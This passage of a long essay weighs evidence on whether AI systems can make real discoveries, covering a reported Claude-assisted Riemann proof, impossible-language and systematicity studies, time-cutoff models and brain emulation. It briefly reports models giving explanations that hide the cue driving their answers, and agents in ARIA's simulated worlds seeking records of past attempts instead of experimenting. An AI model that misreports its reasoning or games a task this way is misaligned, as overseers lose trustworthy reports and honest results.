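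Conrey, who had not yet seen the proof, also said he didn't think any human had been about to find it. A rival claim may prove him wrong. Alessandro Maria Masullo had spent years writing a proof without AI, and months before Alpöge's announcement he had shared a draft of about 900 pages with other mathematicians. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University made the draft public hours after the announcement. Masullo says it is incomplete and that he released it early only because of Alpöge. No computer has checked it. According to a Czech blog post, iDNES.cz's *Riemannova hypotéza padla*, Masullo has worked on the problem for twelve years, and his result, if correct, would be slightly stronger than Alpöge's.

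If Masullo's argument holds up, a person working alone came close to beating Alpöge and Claude. That would weaken the claim that AI did something people could not, but not the claim that a machine can do mathematics this difficult, because Lean has already verified Alpöge and Claude's proof.

### New concepts or a wider search

The proofs are H-creative in Boden's sense because nobody had produced them before, but that alone doesn't mean they contain new concepts. Keating says that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof uses many things that people had "toyed with" but had not had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. His description fits a combination of familiar ideas. But his first impression of the Riemann proof was that it uses something completely different.

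Zador disagrees, though he points out that he is not a mathematician. He says the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell, and that Claude succeeded by searching more widely than a person could. To illustrate this, he used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs, two found with AI and three by people, into 35 fields of mathematics. He then calculated an "effective number" of fields for each proof, which is 1 if all the steps belong to one field and 12 if they are spread evenly over twelve. The Riemann proof scored 12, the highest of the five. It also had the highest share of cases where a step used one from a different field, at 29 per cent.

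This fits what Zador had heard mathematicians say about AI proofs, but it is weak evidence. It covers only five proofs, and the program assigned steps to fields based on the names of files and results. An untidy first proof may also use more fields than it needs. Zador could check this by repeating the exercise with the 76,000-line version. If the spread remained as wide, it would come from the argument itself rather than from untidiness.

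Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The comparison is misleading if it suggests that Claude tried every possibility, because finding a long proof takes the kind of judgement that Penrose thought no algorithm could have. But good judgement doesn't show that Claude invented a concept, since a well-read person with good judgement may also solve a problem using only existing tools.

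Tao had said that a new connection was one of two things that might solve the problem. The proof seems to provide one by applying Stepanov's idea in a distant part of number theory. He may therefore have been right about what the problem needed and wrong only about whether current AI could help find it.

Whether the connection also transforms mathematics depends on what people do with it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, who told Scientific American that a correct proof, once people understood it, would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Chains of theta lifts will have a good claim to be transformational creativity if people begin to solve other problems with them, but will look more like an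 ingenious device if they are useful only for this proof.

### Choosing problems and explaining the answers

People chose the problem. Riemann posed it in 1859, later mathematicians made it famous, and Alpöge had planned since he was a student to work on it. His note also praises the "good taste" of the people at OpenAI involved in its mathematical results. The August result is a partial exception. While working on a problem someone had set, Claude found and wrote up something nobody had asked for. Recognising that a by-product is worth a paper is a small part of choosing what to study, and Claude asked a person to confirm its result.

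Deutsch regards creativity as the ability to create explanations, so for him it also matters whether a proof that nobody understands explains anything. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's point that establishing a theorem is different from explaining why it is true. Tao stressed how long it will take to absorb the work, while Shing-Tung Yau was confident that an explanation accessible to mathematicians would come. Some go further and call such proofs sterile, because they settle a question without anyone learning anything from them. A group named the Association for Human Mathematics has protested against presenting this kind of work as progress in mathematics, and other researchers have dismissed its protest as a profession defending its own interests.

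A proof can still be useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they may now drop the "if". But the machine's output alone did not let anyone see why the hypothesis is true. Much of the work of explaining the proof began after 20 November, and people again relied heavily on AI.

### How selected successes mislead

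Companies announce the problems their models solve, but readers seldom learn how many the models tried. When testers gave AI models a fixed budget to work on 68 of Erdős's problems, the best model solved two, or about 3 per cent. At that rate, a company whose model tried 24,000 problems would have about 700 solutions to publish, and readers who saw only those might conclude that the model could solve almost anything.

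A fixed budget can also make models look worse than they are, since a company may spend millions of dollars on one problem, as OpenAI reportedly did on Navier–Stokes. Whatever the budget, a single verified proof refutes the claim that no computer can help to solve a problem of this kind. But showing that machines are now better mathematicians than people requires a success rate, the cost of each attempt and an estimate of how people would do on the same problems with the same resources. People would have low success rates too, because a problem stays on a list like Erdős's only if everyone who tries it fails.

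### Discoveries that no program can check

Outside mathematics, even a single success can be hard to confirm. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times. If the group is right, much of the credit for the discovery belongs to people, even if the biology is sound. Laboratory work can show what an enzyme does, though it takes far longer than running a proof checker. A record of what the group told Claude, and when, would help settle who had the idea, which laboratory work cannot show.

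Lean did not resolve the dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes, because a proof checker does not establish where a proof came from. But it did prevent a dispute among mathematicians over whether the Riemann proof was correct. Biologists have no equivalent tool, so they may have to argue about credit and correctness at the same time.

In theoretical physics, researchers could use Lean to confirm that the conclusions of a new theory of quantum gravity follow from its assumptions, but only observation can show whether the theory describes nature correctly. The effects that would distinguish these theories are mostly far too small for present instruments to detect. Physicists might therefore be unable to tell whether an AI system that wrote a mathematically flawless theory had discovered anything.

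## Tests of predicted barriers, and tests still to be run

Some critics of neural networks have made claims precise enough to test. The linguist Noam Chomsky said that language models learn real languages no more easily than languages no child could learn. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that nothing about a neural network would make it recombine familiar parts as people do. Researchers have now tested both claims on networks trained for the purpose.

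### Languages no child could learn

Chomsky thinks that children are born with a *universal grammar*, which restricts the languages they can learn and so helps them learn quickly. In human languages, rules depend on how words group into phrases. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. Linguists know of no language with a rule like "put the word for *not* after the third word", though such a rule is simple to state. Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in a 2023 article that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility" (quoted in Bowers and Mitchell, 2025, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*).

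Most proposed barriers concern what machines can't do, but this one is that they can learn too much. A model without human limits might write perfect English but would have learned it by a different process from a child's.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by altering English to create impossible languages. In some, the words of each sentence came in random order, or in an arbitrary order that depended on the sentence's length. In others, all or part of each sentence ran backwards. In the subtlest, the marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural came four words after the verb instead of immediately after it. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a modest language model from 2019, from scratch five times on each language, then measured its *perplexity* on 10,000 new sentences. A perplexity of 20 means a model is as uncertain about the next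 token as someone guessing the roll of a fair twenty-sided die.

Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training, and random order had the highest. But some impossible languages were nearly as easy as English. Shuffling words only within groups of three made little difference, and moving the verb marker made hardly any. When Kallini and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted the marker, the models did best on the version closest to English, though they also learned to count to four.

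Bowers and Mitchell think these results support Chomsky. The hardest language had no word order to learn, and the next hardest had a different arbitrary order for each sentence length, so any learner would struggle with them. They give more weight to the models learning several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. The two sides are testing different claims. The claim that models learn possible and impossible languages with "equal facility" is false of GPT-2 small if it covers every impossible language, but the experiment doesn't show that the model has the same limits as a child.

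Backwards text is a good test because the probability of a whole sentence is the same whether it is read forwards or backwards. A perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions, so any difference comes from the learner. Kallini and colleagues found only a small difference, whereas *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small ended with an average prediction error of 0.83 on English and 1.81 on reversed English. It also reports 1.63 for a language whose rule for negation depended on whether the number of words was odd or even. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the experiment cannot show how much the figures would vary by chance.

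Altered English may also be harder for a model to learn than English but easier than some real language. *Anything Goes?* (2025) tested several language families and found that ease of learning did not separate real languages from impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tests whether altering a language changes its difficulty more than switching to another real language does, and concludes that GPT-2 does not distinguish possible languages from impossible ones.

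The linguist Tim Hunter pointed out in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had not compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. The rule they used for comparison, which puts a marker straight after the verb, is also a counting rule, with a count of zero. A better experiment would teach models two rules of similar complexity, one about phrases and one about counting, in many languages.

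Even then, researchers would lack a human result to compare it with, because nobody can raise a baby on shuffled English. Adults can learn some impossible rules. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian and Japanese, and invented rules that relied on counting words. The volunteers learned both kinds, but activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, increased with learning only for the real rules. A model that learns impossible languages may therefore differ from people in how it learns, but that doesn't limit what it can produce in a real language.

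### Recombining known parts

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property *systematicity* in 1988. A program that manipulates symbols by rules has it automatically, because the same rule builds both sentences. They argued that a neural network could learn one sentence without the other, unless it merely implemented a symbolic program. Their argument was about neural networks, not computers in general.

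Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the claim in a 2023 *Nature* paper. They gave 25 people a small language of nonsense words that stood for coloured circles or operations on them. Someone who saw that "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "dax fep" three red ones could work out that "wif fep" meant three green ones. The participants answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time.

Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on a long series of such puzzles, changing the words' meanings each time. Memorising meanings was useless, so the network had to learn to work them out from a few examples, which researchers call *meta-learning*. It got 82.4 per cent right on the puzzles that people had solved. Some of its training answers contained typical human mistakes, so its score was close to theirs partly because of its training. Lake and Baroni reported that, in another test, the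 network got every item wrong when sentences had more complex structures than those in its training.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) finds "a severe lack of compositionality" in the method. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports failures when the grammar changed, when irrelevant details such as the choice of symbols changed, and even on puzzles like those in training. It adds that Lake and Baroni never explain why their training should guarantee systematic behaviour.

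The failures are good evidence that this network recombines parts less generally than people do. They don't show that networks cannot do it at all, since this one did combine words whose meanings it had just learned. No test score could resolve Fodor and Pylyshyn's separate complaint about explanation. They wanted to know why human minds are systematic, and even a network that behaved as systematically as any person might not explain that.

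### Changing the test afterwards

When a machine passes a test, its critics often say that the test was a bad one, and sometimes they are right. Suppose a critic had predicted in 1990 that no computer would beat the world chess champion, because chess requires general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 but could do almost nothing else. The critic could fairly conclude that chess doesn't require general intelligence, but he would have to admit that his prediction was wrong and trust the reasoning behind it less.

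If a critic then proposes a new test, he should say what it measures that chess did not, and which result would change his mind. Kallini and colleagues ask Chomsky's defenders to do this by inviting them to suggest impossible languages they would find more informative. If a critic names no such result and only says after each success that the task did not need real intelligence, his claim is untestable.

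An objection can still be fair if nobody raises it until a machine succeeds. If the answers had leaked into the training data, the result would be worthless no matter when someone noticed. It also helps to ask whether the objection would apply to a person. Dismissing a machine's proof because the machine had read other people's proofs would mean dismissing most mathematicians' work too. Searle did not change the test, because he said from the start that behaviour could not prove understanding.

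Optimists, too, can make untestable claims. No failure can refute a prediction that machines will "eventually" do something, so such a prediction needs a date, or at least a statement of how much more computing power or data should be enough.

### Why success counts for more than failure

Suppose that a woman is 30 per cent confident that a barrier prevents any computer from having a certain ability, and that a test of it will take place by a set date. If there is no barrier, she thinks machines have a 50 per cent chance of passing by then. If there is one, she still allows a 2 per cent chance of a pass, because the test might be faulty. In 1,000 cases like this, she would expect:

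| | Machine passes | Machine fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 6 | 294 | 300 |
| No barrier | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| Total | 356 | 644 | 1,000 |

If the machine passes, only 6 of the 356 matching cases involve a barrier, so her confidence in the barrier should fall from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent. If it fails, 294 of the 644 matching cases involve a barrier, so her confidence should rise to only about 46 per cent. A barrier makes success very unlikely, but failure is common with or without one, since machines often fail at tasks that later machines can do.

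Different assumed probabilities can change these results considerably. If the test were so easy to cheat on that a machine had a 20 per cent chance of passing despite a barrier, a pass would lower her confidence only to about 15 per cent. If machines were 95 per cent likely to pass without a barrier, a failure would raise her confidence to about 89 per cent. Failure is therefore strong evidence of a barrier only when there is good reason to expect a machine to pass without one. Repeated failures strengthen the evidence, but less than they would if they were independent, because a single missing idea could cause all of them.

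A recorded failure may also be the testers' mistake. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, researchers at Yale University and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers marked wrong on six physics tests and found that only 12 contained physics errors. The others were marked wrong because of faulty questions, incorrect reference answers or grading errors.

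### A machine that solves quantum gravity

Deutsch has accepted a test that could count against his view of current AI. TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you* describes how he joined Sam Altman by video link at an event in Berlin in September 2025. Altman asked him to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. The Decoder reports that Deutsch said this would convince him. He later explained that people recognise one another as general intelligences "by telling their story".

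The concession is significant because Deutsch had long maintained, for example in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (with Siskin), that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If GPT-8 succeeded, it would show that training a program to meet set goals can produce a creator of explanations, which Deutsch doubts. Its success would not persuade Searle, who could accept everything the machine did and still deny that it understood any of it. If GPT-8 failed, that would give Deutsch's view little support, since generations of physicists have failed too.

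It may be hard to agree that anyone has passed this test. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) compares the problem with general relativity. Einstein's theory accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century, but astronomers already knew about the drift, so physicists also wanted a new prediction. The theory implied that the Sun would bend starlight by twice as much as a Newtonian calculation suggested, and astronomers observed this during an eclipse in 1919. Confirming a new prediction from a theory of quantum gravity might take much longer. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a preprint on quantum gravity that a physicist wrote with GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. The preprint does not meet Altman's conditions, because a person led the work and nobody has confirmed the theory.

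The machine's account of how it came to the problem would need checking too. An LLM is trained on many accounts of why quantum gravity matters and could write a convincing one regardless of what had led it there. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models began to favour A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. People also misreport their reasons, so a complete record of the machine's work would be better evidence than its own account.

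A machine's choice of problem would be more impressive if nobody had suggested the problem, so quantum gravity is now a poor candidate because Altman named it in public. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a researcher who let ChatGPT and Claude pick a topic in high-energy physics and write a draft paper together. The models finished in hours, but people then spent weeks checking the draft. The article also reports physicist Suvrat Raju's view that present models lack the scientific taste to choose a question worth asking. Experts could test this by judging a list of research questions, some chosen by machines and some by physicists, and checking years later which had led to useful results.

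### Models that know nothing after a certain date

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard a system that succeeded as AGI.

The test bears directly on a claim by one of his own researchers, Zahavy (2026), who argues in *LLMs can't jump* that LLMs lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he thinks an LLM could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with them. Newton's theory fitted almost all the data, and astronomers had blamed the drift in Mercury's orbit on an unseen planet. Zahavy expects that a machine trained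 to reduce its errors would have done the same.

However, a cutoff in 1906 would test Zahavy's claim much better. In 1907 Einstein published his key assumption, that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and by 1911 he had used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on those papers would start with the insight that Zahavy considers out of reach. By 1906, special relativity had ruled out influences faster than light, while Newton's gravity acted instantly, so a model could detect the conflict between the two theories even without a prediction error to correct.

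Several groups have built models with early cutoffs, though none has reported a fair test of this kind. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe their model talkie, the largest of this type they know of. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, but report no results. They also tested whether models of this type could learn the programming language Python from a few examples. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some problems that needed a single line or a small change to an example, and no others. One model turned a program that encoded messages into a program that decoded them by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

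GPT-1900 is closer to a discovery test. Its developers trained it on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 and then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that the physics of the time could not explain. One of these was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is high enough, however bright it is. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 on a physics evaluation for one version of the rewarded model and recommends a later version as better. The score is hard to interpret without knowing what physicists of 1900 would have scored. The developers also knew which observations would turn out to matter, and by pointing these out to the model they did part of the discovery themselves.

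Information from after the cutoff can also leak in through modern introductions to old books and through misdated documents. Talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, and Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to train it in conversation. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, but notes that even a right answer about an event before the cutoff could come from a modern account. Another check is whether a model predicts descriptions of later events less well. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applied this check to a model of classical Chinese and found a similar decline in models whose texts did not stop in 1840, so the decline does not prove that the cutoff worked.

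The main reason to expect these models to fail is that they are weak. In *Chronologic* (2026), talkie scored a little over 20 per cent on questions about the knowledge of past periods, while two leading modern models scored more than 90. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough historical text to build a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which was far less capable than the systems that proved theorems in 2026. If such a model had only a 5 per cent chance of finding general relativity when no barrier existed, and the other numbers stayed the same, its failure would raise confidence in a barrier from 30 per cent to just 31. Researchers would learn more by starting with easier inventions and measuring how the success rate changes as the models grow.

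Disguising a discovery would be a cheaper way to hide it from a modern model. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms. This may not hide enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent with made-up ones, which is no better than guessing. But it got relativity right every time, even with made-up names, because a formula containing (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

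Invented worlds avoid this problem because their laws do not appear in any book. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, had AI agents experiment in simulated worlds to work out hidden rules. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. If agents succeeded in a world where such shortcuts were impossible, that would be good evidence that machines can discover laws, although an invented world with tidy rules may be much easier to understand than the real one.

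### What one child sees and hears

Other researchers limit a model's data to what a child gets. Bowers and Mitchell argue that LLMs lack human inborn biases, and part of their evidence is that LLMs need many orders of magnitude more language than infants do. A model that learned a language from one childhood's worth of experience would count strongly against the view that a learner needs a built-in grammar.

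In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on recordings from a head camera that a boy named Sam wore for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of his waking life, and trained the network to match frames with the words people were saying at the time. When tested on which of four pictures from the recordings showed, for example, a ball, the network was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet scored 66.7 per cent. Vong's network scored 34.7 per cent on unfamiliar pictures of objects. When the researchers scrambled which words went with which frames in training, the network did little better than guessing.

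This shows that a network can learn the meanings of some nouns from a small part of one child's experience without any built-in knowledge of language. It doesn't show that a network could learn grammar that way. People also helped the network by transcribing the speech, so it never had to pick words out of a stream of sound. And the camera pointed where Sam turned his head, and adults often talked about what had caught his attention, so his own intelligence helped select the data.

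Bria Long and colleagues later collected almost 500 hours of recordings from many families. Models trained on these recordings improved with more data but did worse than models trained on carefully selected collections, especially at vision. Supporters of inborn knowledge can fairly cite this result. But a camera does not record what a child touches or tastes, and the model cannot pick up a ball or ask what it is. A robot that learned through its own actions for two years would be a closer comparison to a child.

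### Emulated brains

Brain emulation tests the simulation argument most directly. If an emulated animal behaved like the original in situations its builders had not prepared for, Landgrebe and Smith would have to give up their view that nobody can model such a system adequately. The result would also count against Roli and colleagues, who say that some behaviour of organisms is not computable. The animal would not have to be clever, since their claim is about organisms in general.

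Researchers have found it easier to map nervous systems than to emulate them. In 1986 they published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but they still have no emulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how chemicals that drift between them change their activity.

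In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation in which every neuron follows the same equation and only the wiring differs. When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons help the fly feed. This is a success for coarse models, but the simulation did not learn and had no body.

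In 2025 another collaboration published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 500 million connections. That year a team also used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate about 9 million neurons, roughly as many as in a mouse's whole cortex, but with generic wiring rather than a particular mouse's. Images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex take up 1,400 terabytes, so a whole human brain at that resolution would need more than a billion terabytes.

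Failure would be hard to interpret, because a missing detail could always explain it. Success could also mislead, because the builders might tune the simulation's millions of adjustable numbers until it reproduced the recordings they had, without capturing what the brain was doing. They could guard against this by predicting how the animal would behave after an injury or in an unfamiliar maze before observing it.

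### A search for physics that no computer can follow

Discovering a physical process that no computer can simulate would refute the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, but it would affect claims about minds only if brains used that process. Penrose expects to find such a process in the collapse of quantum superpositions, so physicists could begin by looking for collapses that standard quantum theory does not predict.

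Some physicists have looked for signs that gravity causes quantum collapse. On the simplest version of this idea, charged particles should constantly give off faint radiation. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported that a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy had picked up too little radiation for that version to be right, though Penrose's own version may not predict any. Other physicists put larger and larger objects into superposition to see whether they stop behaving as quantum theory predicts. A group in Vienna has done this with sodium particles of more than 5,000 atoms and found no sign of a limit. An experimenter who did find a limit would have to rule out ordinary decoherence as the cause.

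Even a confirmed collapse might be random or follow a computable rule. No list of measurements could rule out both possibilities, because every list is finite and some program can print it. Physicists would first need a well-tested non-computable theory, which nobody yet has. Biologists would then have to find the process in neurons and show that people lose some ability when it stops.
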